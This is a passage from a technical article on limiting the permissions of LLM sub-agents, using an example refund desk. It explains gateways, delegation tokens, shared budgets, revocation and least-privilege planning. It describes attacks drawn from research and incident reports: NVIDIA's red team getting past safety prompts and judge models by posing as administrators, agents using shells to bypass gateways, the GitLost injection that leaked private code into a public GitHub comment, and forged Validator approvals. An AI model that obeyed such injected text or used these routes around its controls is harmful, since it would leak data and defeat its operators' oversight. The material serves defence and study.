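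In both the practice simulator and the test, an ordinary tool fails once and then works. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that a retry always succeeds, which isn't true of real services. Even the best trained model failed in nearly a fifth of the scenarios. The shop should leave a general administration tool off Notification's list rather than rely on Notification to avoid it when the email service times out.

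### Hidden tools and blocked tools

Even when a tool is off the list, Notification's model can still write `issue_refund`. It may have read the name in a case note or an error message, or simply guessed it. What happens next depends on the *tool wrapper*, the code in the agent's program that receives a tool call and carries it out:

```
shown to Notification:    send_email
known to the wrapper:     send_email, issue_refund, read_order, ...
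```

If all sub-agents share one wrapper that runs any tool registered with it, the refund goes through. A hidden tool is blocked only if some code also checks the tool's name when the call arrives. The wrapper is a good place for this check because it has the arguments and the case's stage, which it needs to apply the stage's rules in full. But the wrapper runs inside the agent's own program, so if Notification also had a tool for running commands, it could bypass the wrapper and contact the payment service directly.

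A *gateway* (also called a proxy) is a separate program that passes requests on to the services. Uppala built one for MCP. Each agent carries a signed token containing its role, and a policy file lists the domains each role may use. The gateway filters the tool list by domain and checks the domain again on every call, so a call to a tool name that the model invented or copied from hostile text should fail. This second check matters more for security than the filtering, but the experiments focused on which tools models chose from the list. On a single machine, filtering took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and at most 4.4 milliseconds for 99% of requests.

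Keeping the rules in one file also makes them easier to inspect than instructions spread over many prompts. Uppala estimates that listing the permitted tools for a collection of 500 would add about 25,000 tokens to every request.

The domains are too coarse for the refund desk, however, because the payments tag would let the Payment sub-agent call every payments tool for any amount. The gateway must also identify the calling sub-agent. If all five share an identity, it can't distinguish Notification's refund request from Payment's. It also trusts the tags, so an attacker who could alter the tool collection or forge a role token would get past both checks.

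### Shells, keys and outgoing connections

The routes around wrappers and gateways are common in practice. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same four problems:

- People could use the agent without having permission to.
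- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- The agent could read passwords and keys in plain text.

NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents or the share that had each problem, so the list shows what to look for but not how common each problem is. NVIDIA also recommends its own sandbox, among others.

In the first and most common problem, some agents held individual employees' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. At the shop, an employee without refund rights could then request a refund through an agent that had them. The shop's payment records would show a normal refund by an authorised agent. This is a clear case of the confused deputy problem. NVIDIA advises giving an agent no more permissions than the person using it has.

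Code execution is the main problem for endpoint restrictions. Many developers give an agent a *shell*, a tool that runs text commands on a computer, and list the commands it may use. This gives limited protection because programming agents need commands that run tests or install packages, and these can execute any code an attacker has put in the tests or packages. A second model that reviews commands is likely to approve them because they are part of ordinary work. An agent without a shell may still be able to get code run if it can write files, because some settings files contain commands that another program runs later. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system limit the agent to a folder where nothing can be executed.

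If Notification had a shell, it could send the refund request directly, bypassing the wrapper and the gateway. The payment service would still reject the request if Notification's key worked only for email. But often several agents share a key, or a more powerful one is stored on the same computer. The red team found keys in settings files, command histories and code repositories. NVIDIA recommends storing keys in a separate program, issuing a short-lived key for one narrow task and cancelling it afterwards.

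A check in the payment service is the hardest to bypass, because the money can't move without that service. The service also has the order's records. The rule on `paid` would reject this request even if it came with Payment's key, because 90 dollars have already been refunded on a 90-dollar order. But the service has no information about the workflow's purpose. If the first refund had been 40 dollars for a late delivery, a second refund of 50 dollars would satisfy the rule, and the service would need to identify Notification as the sender to reject it.

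A firewall can block the request by allowing Notification's computer to connect only to the gateway. It usually can't distinguish one endpoint from another, because requests to read a payment and to issue a refund go to the same address. Its main use here is to force requests through the gateway. The payment service should also refuse connections from anywhere except the gateway.

Network limits slowed the red team, which had to work through the agent and restart the session when the model began to refuse. But the team could often still get the agent to reveal its keys in the chat window. Somebody has to read an agent's answers, so the agent always has at least one way to send information out.

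The defence NVIDIA's red team met most often was a prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The team got past both on several systems, often by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging, much as the claims of rank had worked on Haiku.

### The gap between scope and reach

A sub-agent's reach exceeds its scope when one permission covers more than its name suggests. The shell is an extreme case. A more common one is a general HTTP tool, which looks harmless on a tool list but can send a request to any web address. If the shop gave Notification such a tool with a key that every service accepts, Notification's reach would grow from 3 field-endpoint pairs to all 80. A gateway could reduce this reach by allowing only certain addresses and request types, but someone would have to work out which requests carry out which action. According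 to Zhou and Zhang, ceLLMate does this for agents that use a web browser, by linking an action such as making a purchase to its requests.

One endpoint can also have several effects. Suppose the shop adds an endpoint that cancels an order and automatically refunds the customer. Any sub-agent with permission to cancel orders can then issue refunds, even though its scope doesn't list them. The effects may also depend on the arguments. For example, a call to send an email can disclose a whole file if it includes an attachment.

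Zhou and Zhang propose writing an *effect contract* for each tool, specifying what data the tool may read and send, who may receive the data and what the tool may change elsewhere. A gateway could compare the contract with the policy before allowing a call. If the contract omits an effect, the check misses it, and if the contract lists an effect that can't happen, the check may block useful work. Somebody also has to update the contract when the tool's behavior changes. If the email service begins copying every message to an outside analytics company, the tool's name and arguments stay the same, but the shop is now disclosing data to someone new.

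### From a policy to a credential

Restrictions can also disappear while a system is putting them into effect. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send an approved summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that grants permission to send mail without limiting either one. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any message to anyone. Each component has followed its own rules, and checking that the credential is genuine can't restore the lost restrictions.

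Zhou and Zhang state the condition that such a system has to meet. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls would allow, and the function α describes these effects in the policy's own terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Then

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

The controls must allow only effects that the policy permits. A system that allows forbidden emails violates this condition even if nobody sends one for months.

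For the refund desk, let the policy permit Notification to send Ana the approved confirmation for order 1182 and nothing else. The shop could implement it in several ways:

| Controls | Emails they allow | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| A key that permits sending email | any text to anyone | no |
| The same key, with a gateway that fills in Ana's address | any text to Ana | no |
| The gateway holds the key and fills in both the address and the approved text | the confirmation to Ana | yes |
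| The gateway refuses all email | none | yes |

In the first row, an email to Bob is in the set on the left but not in the set on the right. The restriction in the second row fixes the recipient but still lets Notification promise Ana money. That restriction would also be useless if Notification held the key and could contact the email service directly, because E covers every route, not just the intended one. The condition covers only security. A system that blocks everything meets it, as the last row shows, so the shop has to measure false denials separately.

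The third row also needs a qualification. If the policy permits one confirmation email, a gateway that would send it twice violates the policy. For limits like this, the sets have to contain sequences of effects, and the gateway has to keep a record of what it has already sent.

Software can check the condition automatically only under fairly strong assumptions. Someone must write the policy and the effect contracts in a simple formal language, α must not overlook any effect, and no request may bypass the controls. Even then, the check shows only that the controls implement the policy. If the shop's policy names the wrong address for Ana, her confirmation will still go there.

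### Private code in a public comment

A case from July 2026 shows how data can leak through a system with most of these enforcement points. GitHub stores software projects in *repositories*, some public and some private. Its Agentic Workflows feature lets developers describe a routine job in plain text and have an agent carry it out. One such job is answering the *issues* (reports and questions) that people post.

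To guard against hijacked agents, GitHub's designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't and would misuse permitted channels, according to *Under the hood* (GitHub, March 2026). The agent runs in an isolated container behind a firewall. An MCP gateway outside the container holds the key for GitHub's tools, and another program holds the key for the language model. The agent can't change anything on GitHub directly, so it submits proposed changes. After it finishes, code checks their type and number and removes unwanted content such as web links and secrets. When the feature entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) described read-only permissions as the default.

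On 7 July, the security company Noma disclosed an attack it called GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting one crafted issue in a public repository. The workflow Noma tested could read public issues, post comments and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in the issue led the agent to copy private data into a public comment.

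As GitHub describes them, the controls could let this through because each checked a single step, while the harm came from combining two permitted steps. The workflow had permission to read the private repository and to post a comment. The agent didn't need to steal a key, because the gateway would use one for it. The traffic went to GitHub, which the firewall has to permit. Code that looks for passwords and web links wouldn't normally remove an ordinary paragraph from a private document.

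By default, agents can read only the current repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. An organisation has to add a key before agents can read other private repositories. If the developer leaves out the `allowed-repos` setting, the agent can read every repository the key gives access to, according to GitHub's documentation. A developer who adds a key for one private project may therefore expose all the others it covers. Setting `allowed-repos` to `current` limits the agent to the repository where the workflow runs.

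The organisation presumably meant to permit public comments based on public information. The controls also allowed public comments based on private information, so they violated Zhou and Zhang's condition even before any attack. In its March post, GitHub had announced rules for the coming months that would depend on whether data are public or private. Such a rule could block public comments once an agent has read anything private.

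The problem extends beyond GitHub's product. *GitInject* (2026) explains that agents in automated programming workflows have to read text from outsiders, yet they also hold a repository token and can post comments. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' AI tools. It advises treating any workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate with outsiders.

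GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, still places a gateway between a read-only agent and the part of the system that can make changes. The gateway controls who can post a comment, but it doesn't by itself control which data the comment may contain. An organisation that needs private code to answer public questions could have one agent read the code and another answer the questions, with an employee approving whatever passes between them.

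## Passing data and authority from one stage to the next

An employee can keep private code out of a public comment by checking everything one agent passes to another. But a refund desk handles hundreds of cases a day, too many for people to check every handover, so its sub-agents mostly pass on results and permissions without human review. This can make the workflow unsafe even when every sub-agent stays within its own scope.

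One danger is that a summary can hide where a claim came from. Suppose a customer writes that a manager has already approved a full refund, and Intake summarises the message as "coat arrived damaged, full refund approved". Payment receives only this summary, which comes from another part of the shop's own system and doesn't show that the approval is just the customer's claim.

The other danger is that two stages can combine their permissions to do something neither could do alone. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on Android phones, known as collusion. One app can read the user's Gmail credentials and another has internet access, so together they can send the credentials to an outsider. At the refund desk, Fraud review can read a customer's postal address and Notification can send email, so together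 they could leak the address.

### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation prevents a sub-agent from gaining authority when another agent hands it a task. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents run, expresses this as an intersection. Let p₀ be the person who starts the task and p₁ to pₖ the agents that pass it along. The last agent may use only

authₖ = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ).

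Each further agent adds a set to the intersection, so the result can stay the same or shrink but never grow. Here is an example in which an employee starts a refund case and Verification starts a helper to look up the delivery:

| Link in the chain | Endpoints it holds | Endpoints left after intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | read order, read delivery, issue refund | all three |
| Orchestrator | everything except change profile | all three |
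| Verification | read order, read delivery, read refund history | read order, read delivery |
| Helper | read delivery | read delivery |

Verification loses access to the refund history because the employee doesn't have it.

If a trainee without refund rights starts the case, the intersection of her permissions and Payment's single endpoint is empty. SARC then aborts the workflow instead of letting Payment act on its own authority, so an employee with refund rights has to start the case. This fixes the flaw NVIDIA's red team found most often, in which people used an agent to do things they had no permission to do themselves.

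An empty intersection can also result from a design mistake. If Payment started Notification, the intersection of "issue refund" and "send email" would be empty, and no customer would get a confirmation. The orchestrator should start both, even if the refund amount passes from Payment to Notification.

SARC's test doesn't catch an intersection that is too small but not empty. In the table, Verification can still read the order and the delivery, so it would continue and might approve a refund without checking earlier refunds. The shop should also list the endpoints each stage can't work without, and stop if any are missing.

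Some actions need permission from several people. By default, SARC requires all of them to agree, as when a purchase needs approval from a requester, a manager and the finance department. Designers must specify when one person's approval is enough, as when any senior clinician can approve an action in an emergency.

The intersection has no effect if a service checks only the sub-agent's own key, which may permit much more. Besanson therefore requires tools to act on the authority of the whole chain. Prohibitions must also pass down the chain. Otherwise an agent could get around a prohibition by starting another agent without it, which Besanson calls *constraint laundering*. Sometimes the next agent lacks the data to apply an inherited rule. Payment, for example, never receives the `paid` field, so it can't apply the limit on it. SARC applies such a rule at the last point in the chain that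 has the necessary data.

### Tokens for one task and one action

Many designs use signed tokens to let services verify these narrower permissions. *CAPMAS* compares three kinds. With a standard identity token, an agent that handles a company's projects may also inherit unrelated access to personnel records. With OAuth Token Exchange, an agent can swap its token for a narrower one, but it has to contact a server to do so. The holder of a *Macaroon* can add restrictions without contacting a server, and later holders can't remove them.

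*AIP* (2026) also records the delegation. Each agent adds a signed block that names the sender, the recipient and the purpose, and verification fails if a block widens the permissions set before it. An investigator can then trace who passed the authority to whom.

For the 90-dollar refund on order 1182, Payment's token could contain:

```
holder:       Payment, in this case only
action:       issue_refund
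order:        1182
amount:       90 dollars at most
expires:      10 minutes after issue
uses:         1
may pass on:  no
```

*AgentCap* has similar fields. Its gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, remaining uses and revocation status, and confirms that the token names the agent presenting it. Notification therefore couldn't use Payment's token even if it found a copy in a log. An agent can pass on a token only for the same action and resource, with no more uses and no later expiry. Each handover must also reduce the number of further handovers allowed, so the chain can't continue forever.

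Muruaga uses an even narrower token for approvals. It includes a hash, a short code computed from the exact action, target and parameters. If a manager approves a refund of $240 and the agent requests $241, the hash doesn't match and the gateway refuses the request. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway also rejected expired tokens, used tokens and tokens from another session.

### A forged approval and a poisoned source

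A valid token proves that someone with the right key signed it, but the signer may have been deceived or compromised. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens then. They built a pipeline with four parts:

- The Supervisor, an ordinary program, passes each task along in a fixed order.
- The Researcher retrieves a document and summarises it.
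- The Validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task.
- The Executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records.

The Researcher and the Validator both used a Gemma 4 model. The study included 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three runs of each task in every setting.

In the *forged approval* attack, the attacker replaced the Validator with code that approved every task without calling the model. In the *poisoned source* attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed someone had already reviewed and approved the task. The Validator then read the summary without knowing its source.

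The defence had two parts, both outside the models. The Executor required a signed, single-use token for the task, and a separate policy check determined, independently of the Validator's decision, whether the task was permitted.

| Attack | Token and policy check | Unsafe tasks carried out | Unsafe tasks where the attack defeated the review | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
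| Forged approval | on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned source | off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Poisoned source | on | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the checks on, the forged approval did no damage, even though the attacker still controlled the Validator. The poisoned source never got an unsafe task approved, with or without the checks. Its claims were so blatant that the Validator became overly strict and also rejected about half the legitimate tasks. This rejection rate was 59.3% without the checks and 49.1% with them, but the checks can't have caused the fall because they can only block more tasks. Safin and colleagues attribute it to variation in the Validator's judgement.

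They reduced these false denials with an extra call to the same model, which removed claims of prior approval from the summary before the Validator read it. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator then wrongly approved 3 of the 72 runs with unsafe tasks (4.2%), but the checks stopped all three. A subtler claim from an attacker might get past this filter.

#### When the compromised stage holds the signing key

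Safin and colleagues also tested the two checks separately and together, this time with one run per task and an attacker who held the signing key. The token alone gave no protection, because the compromised Validator could sign a valid token for any task, and a signature shows only where a task came from, not whether it is permitted. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe task, as did the two checks together.

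Tokens may still stop attackers who don't have the key, but the study didn't test this. The refund desk should keep the key in a program outside the sub-agents, so an attacker who takes over Verification can't sign a refund.

The policy check's perfect score should also be treated with caution. Safin and colleagues first derived the policy from the same labels they used to grade the tasks. They then wrote an independent list of permitted actions and resources, which also let no unsafe task through. But this list matched the labels on all 60 tasks, so every unsafe task could be recognised from its action and resources alone. A refund for a coat that the customer never sent back involves the same action and resources as a legitimate refund. To stop it, the policy check would have to read the warehouse's records.

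### Combinations of permitted actions

A policy that checks each action separately can't stop Fraud review and Notification from jointly leaking an address. Muruaga's gateway therefore keeps a history of the session across every agent in the chain, and a list of actions that must not occur together in one session. When an agent passes on authority, the gateway intersects the permissions but combines the prohibitions, so no later agent can drop a prohibition.

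The gateway also sets budgets, such as one for irreversible actions. Each agent inherits the amount already used, so handing over the task doesn't reset the count. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach within its damage budget never increase along the chain. They may stay the same, though the default settings multiply the budget's ceiling by 0.7 at each handover, leaving about 34% after three.

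A second proof concerns combinations. If every forbidden outcome requires a pair of actions on the list, no sequence of permitted actions can produce it. When the second action arrives, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The list covers every forbidden outcome.
2. The gateway decides on one request at a time. Otherwise two agents could ask at once, and neither action would be in the history yet.
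3. The list doesn't change during the session.

Muruaga tested the first assumption on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions. With the full list, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but with one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. The list didn't help much against attacks that need only one permitted action, 60.4% of which got through.

In another test, on AgentDojo, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model and inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. Without the gateway, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time, depending on the domain. With it, none succeeded. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. For attacks that altered things such as calendars or scheduled payments, a separate check of each action against the declared task cut the rate from 90.5% to 12.1%. In ordinary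 use, the gateway lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points if a simulated person could approve some requests, and by 13.9 points if not.

If such a list prohibited reading a profile and sending an email in the same session, the refund desk could not email customers a confirmation after a fraud review. Muruaga allows exceptions for tasks that need both actions, but an exception also allows the leak. Letting the gateway fill in the email's recipient and text would be safer.

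An attacker can also read the data in one session and send it in another. Muruaga's gateway allows this because it keeps a separate history for each session.

### Following data from agent to agent

Muruaga's history records which actions happened but not whether data from one reached the other. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent tracks the connections. It builds a graph in which each user, agent, tool and database is a node, and each message or result is an arrow. People or a model label the nodes in advance, for example by how trustworthy an agent is or how much harm a tool could do. Rules then apply to paths through the graph. In simplified form, one reads:

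```
deny   agent A -> ... -> tool B
when   A is unverified and B is more than low-risk
```

In their example, a user installs a web search agent from an unknown developer. Whenever the user searches, the search agent asks the household's smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and has permission to open the door, so a check of its permissions alone would not block the call. SEAgent blocks it because the path begins at an unverified agent.

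On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced successful attacks from 39.1% to 0%. On another benchmark, it stopped only two legitimate tasks, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia. But these tests used single agents. Ji and colleagues tested attacks between agents only in case studies like the one above. They also ran a benchmark with several agents, but without labels or rules, so it doesn't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation.

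At the refund desk, a rule against paths from untrusted text to the refund endpoint would block every refund, because each one starts with a customer's message. The shop would have to trust some results once they have been checked, such as an order number that code has matched to the customer's account. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule leaves the path open.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) separates trusted from untrusted processing. A trusted agent plans the work and has full permissions. When a tool returns untrusted text, the trusted agent receives only a label such as `#DATA1`. If it needs a fact from the text, it asks an untrusted agent, which has few or no permissions, to find it. The answer also comes back as a label.

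CaMeL also hides untrusted text from its planner, but the values in that text can still be unsafe. Ji and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who asks an agent to let in her daughter, whose ID is in a message. An attacker adds a false ID to the message, and CaMeL carries out the correct plan with the wrong ID. Prompt Flow Integrity would alert the user before passing an untrusted value to a powerful tool. It also asks the user before letting the trusted agent follow instructions from untrusted text, such as an installation guide.

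Kim and colleagues tested it with four models on modified versions of AgentDojo and of AgentBench OS, a benchmark of computer tasks:

| | AgentDojo, without → with | AgentBench OS, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which an attack succeeded | 39–81% → 0% | 95–100% → 0% |
| Tasks completed with no successful attack | 27.8% → 55.7% | 2.6% → 67.8% |
| Average time per task | 5.5 → 8.9 seconds | 3.2 → 9.9 seconds |

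(The first row gives the range across models.)

The finding of zero successful attacks depends on the user, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as blocked whenever the system raised an alert. The system raised about 1.5 alerts per task on AgentDojo and 1.1 on AgentBench OS, and a user who approves them out of habit would let some attacks through. Most of the lost tasks failed because the models, which date from 2024, handled the labels badly. Newer models may handle them better.

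### Several agents and one shared limit

Two agents can together exceed a limit that each respects, even if every agent uses correct data. Suppose the shop runs two copies of Payment, and a customer opens two cases for order 1182 at almost the same moment. Each copy has a token for one 90-dollar refund. Both requests reach the check before either refund is recorded, so `paid` is 0 for both, and the shop refunds 180 dollars on a 90-dollar order.

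*Global Coherence* (2026) contains a general proof that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents may each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Having them check each other's work doesn't help, because none of them can see the total.

One solution is to keep the total in one place and reserve the money there before sending the refund. The reservation has to be *atomic*, a single step that no other request can interrupt:

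```
reserve(order, decision, amount):
    as one indivisible step:
        if this decision already has a reservation: return it
        if paid + reserved + amount > order total: refuse
        add amount to reserved
        save and return the reservation
```

The first copy reserves 90 dollars. The second request would bring the total to 180, so the code rejects it. When the payment service confirms the first refund, the code moves the 90 dollars from `reserved` to `paid` in another atomic step. The lock in the refund desk's original check also prevents the double refund, but the shop would have to hold that lock until the payment service responds.

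*Global Coherence* also describes dividing the budget in advance, which doesn't require a central total. If four agents share a daily limit of $1,000, each gets $250. Their combined spending can't exceed the limit, but an agent that has refunded $240 must refuse a $90 refund even if the other three have spent nothing.

When a parent agent gives part of its budget to a sub-agent, the software has to subtract that amount from the parent's budget. *Concordat* (2026) does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 dollars could hand over −50 and end up with 150. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, relies on Rust's compiler to prevent double spending. Each expenditure uses up the budget object and returns a new one with the remainder. The compiler rejects code that reuses the old object, but this protects only the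 code inside that program.

#### Lost replies and retries

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that dividing a budget correctly doesn't prevent overspending when messages get lost or arrive twice. Their system reserves the maximum charge before it sends a request. It ties the reservation to that exact action and recipient, and gives it an identifier that repeated attempts must reuse. A gateway checks the reservation before it first accepts the request. The refund desk already uses such an identifier to keep a retry from paying twice. A reservation would also cover two other failures:

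| What goes wrong | Without a reservation | With one |
|---|---|---|
| The refund succeeds after the time-out | another agent may already have spent the same money | the money stays reserved |
| Payment crashes before sending the request | no money is lost, but nobody may notice | the money stays reserved until the shop confirms that nothing was sent |

The budget was not exceeded in any of the failures that Zhu and Wang tested. However, reserved money may stay blocked when no refund took place. The shop should therefore check unresolved refunds with the payment service instead of releasing the money after a fixed time.

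### Withdrawing permission from a running agent

A manager might approve the 240-dollar refund and then learn that someone has stolen the customer's account. If she withdraws her approval after Payment has received its token, a service that checks only the signature and expiry will still accept the token. The gateway must therefore also check whether the token has been revoked.

A revocation takes time to reach every agent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a bank with ten agents, in which someone compromises a payment agent and the revocation must pass down three levels of delegation. Each message takes 10 time steps, and agents continue to act in the meantime. Short expiry times help less when agents are fast. In another simulated scenario, one agent takes 100 actions per step, so a permission that lasts 60 steps would allow up to 6,000 actions. A permission limited to 50 uses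 would run out during the first step. For refunds, the safest limit is a single use.

The shop also has to work out which agents a revocation affects. Suppose Notification serves both refunds and deliveries, and Verification has started a helper on the courier's computers. Shutting down every agent below the refund workflow would stop delivery emails too, while shutting down only those on the shop's own computers would miss the helper. *VERA* (2026) treats delegation as a graph and removes only the withdrawn connection e. The agents that lose their authority are

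reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

that is, those that could receive authority before the change but have no path to it afterwards. Notification keeps working because deliveries still authorise it, and the helper loses its access. The formula assumes that one valid path is enough. If an action needs everyone's consent, as in SARC's default, losing one path should stop it.

Notification must not use its remaining authority to finish the revoked refund case, so its tokens should name the case.

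Even after every affected agent has lost its authority, a request may still be on its way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that a message, a reservation or a prepared transaction can outlast the permission behind it. Its protocol treats a revocation as complete only when nothing already sent can still lead to a protected action. For the stolen account, the shop could proceed in this order:

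1. The payment service refuses any new request that depends on the withdrawn approval.
2. The orchestrator stops the agents working on the case and cancels queued requests.
3. Code checks the outcome of every request the service had already accepted.
4. The shop releases the reserved money only if no refund took place.

Access has to be revoked at the service first because an agent may not stop immediately. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can continue after its parent changes the plan, and that a saved result can remain available after an agent loses access to the source. Revoking Fraud review's access to the profile doesn't remove the customer's address from its context, so the shop should also end that session and delete any copies passed to other stages. If the refund has already gone through, the shop has to ask the bank to reverse it.

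## Finding the smallest scope that still works

The shop would have less to revoke if each sub-agent held only the permissions it needed. The limits in the refund table were set by hand, based on the purpose of each stage. The shop could also study which permissions its agents have used, have software work out what a plan requires, or look for another plan that requires less access.

### Purpose and logs

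To set a scope by hand, an engineer asks what would go wrong in the stage without each field or endpoint. The shop can check the answers by replaying past cases with one permission removed. If Verification reaches the same decisions without the order items, it probably doesn't need them.

Logs take less effort because most systems already record what their agents use. Accounts can hold far more permissions than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one company's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed.

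But a log can easily lack any record of a rare legitimate need. Suppose one refund in 500 requires Fraud review to read the postal address, and the shop withdraws every permission that went unused in the last 300 cases. The chance that the log contains no such refund is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. The shop would need about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Logs also include unnecessary access, because they record what an agent did, whether or not it needed to. If an old prompt told Verification to open the customer's profile every time, the log would show it using the profile endpoint on every case. Logs also record access during a successful attack as use. The same paper therefore recommends that an owner review any permission an agent keeps requesting. Frequent use shows that the agent relies on the permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it permanently.

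### MiniScope, a search for the cheapest permissions

Nobody knows a general assistant's task in advance, but the agent can submit a plan before it acts. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers such a plan. It uses the permissions that services already define for OAuth, the standard behind "connect your Google account" buttons. Each permission allows a fixed group of operations.

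The obvious method is to take the narrowest permission for each call and combine them. This can give too much, because several permissions may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, that is true of 24 of the 37 operations. Suppose the shop's services offered these three permissions, and Verification planned to read one order and one delivery record:

| Permission | Operations it allows | Cost |
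|---|---|---|
| Orders | read order, list orders | 2 |
| Deliveries | read delivery, list deliveries | 2 |
| Case lookup | read order, read delivery, read refund history | 3 |

The narrowest permission for each call gives Orders and Deliveries, at a total cost of 4. Case lookup covers both calls for 3. MiniScope finds such answers with an integer program. Let x(v) be 1 if the system grants permission v and 0 if it doesn't. The program then has to

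minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v),

on condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one granted permission allows it. Permissions that the user granted earlier stay fixed at 1, so the program looks only for the cheapest addition.

The quality of the answer depends on the weight given to each permission. Zhu and colleagues base a permission's weight on the number of operations it allows, so reading an email counts the same as deleting one. The shop in the table might consider the refund history more sensitive than two lists. Adding up the weights also counts an operation twice if two permissions allow it, so the set with the lowest total doesn't always allow the fewest operations. Developers can substitute their own weights.

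Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. They also gave several models the same plans and asked them to choose the permissions. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed 3–12% more operations than MiniScope's, depending on the type of task, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 28–119% more. Because the test used MiniScope's choices as the standard, it couldn't have shown that they were excessive. It does show that models, at least those of 2025, are poor at a calculation that ordinary software does exactly.

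MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. For tasks that involved several applications, asking GPT-5 to choose the permissions instead roughly quadrupled the time and cost about 6 cents per request.

The researchers then applied the solver to commercial products and found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permission for 50 operations when 32 would have covered the actions it offered. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the connector was advertised as read-only. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

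MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. In one of the paper's examples, a hostile email tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds this step to its plan, which now requires full access to Gmail, and the user has to notice that something is wrong when prompted for permission. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to answer a permission prompt for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also doesn't check arguments, so a permission to issue refunds would cover a refund of any amount.

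### When another plan needs less

An exact solver can still grant too much if the plan itself is intrusive. Suppose Verification has to establish whether a parcel reached the customer. It could read her profile and compare her address with the one in the courier's record, or it could rely on the delivery status:

| Plan | Fields × endpoints | Within Verification's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the addresses | 6 × 4 = 24 pairs | no, it needs the postal address and the profile endpoint |
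| Use the delivery status | 5 × 3 = 15 pairs | yes |

A solver given the first plan would correctly report that the plan needs all 24 pairs. But if the delivery status is reliable, the job needs only 15.

Zhou and Zhang express the aim as a condition. Let Πq(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The planner should look for a plan

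π ∈ Πq(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

It should ask for more access only if it finds no such plan. If the courier often marks lost parcels as delivered, the second plan doesn't meet the quality threshold. The shop could then extend Verification's scope, or have code compare the addresses and report only whether they match.

Sometimes no plan clearly needs the least access. The verification stage could instead email the customer to ask whether the parcel arrived. This would expose no address to the model but would open a channel to an outsider with an interest in the answer. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the owner such plans side by side, with the access each one needs. They also suggest granting a little access first, since an agent may have to explore before it can tell what each plan requires.

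### Showing the planner what permissions cost

A planner must know which plan is less intrusive before it can prefer that plan. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes *elastic least privilege*, a design in which each permission has a penalty that the planner sees before choosing.

The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, up to a ceiling set by its owner, and pays for them by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. (The paper calls this limit the envelope, and uses "ceiling" for a list of combinations that no agent may ever hold.) The cost per minute is

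s × Σ (h × w),

summed over the borrowed permissions. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps making requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel. With one of these three present s is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

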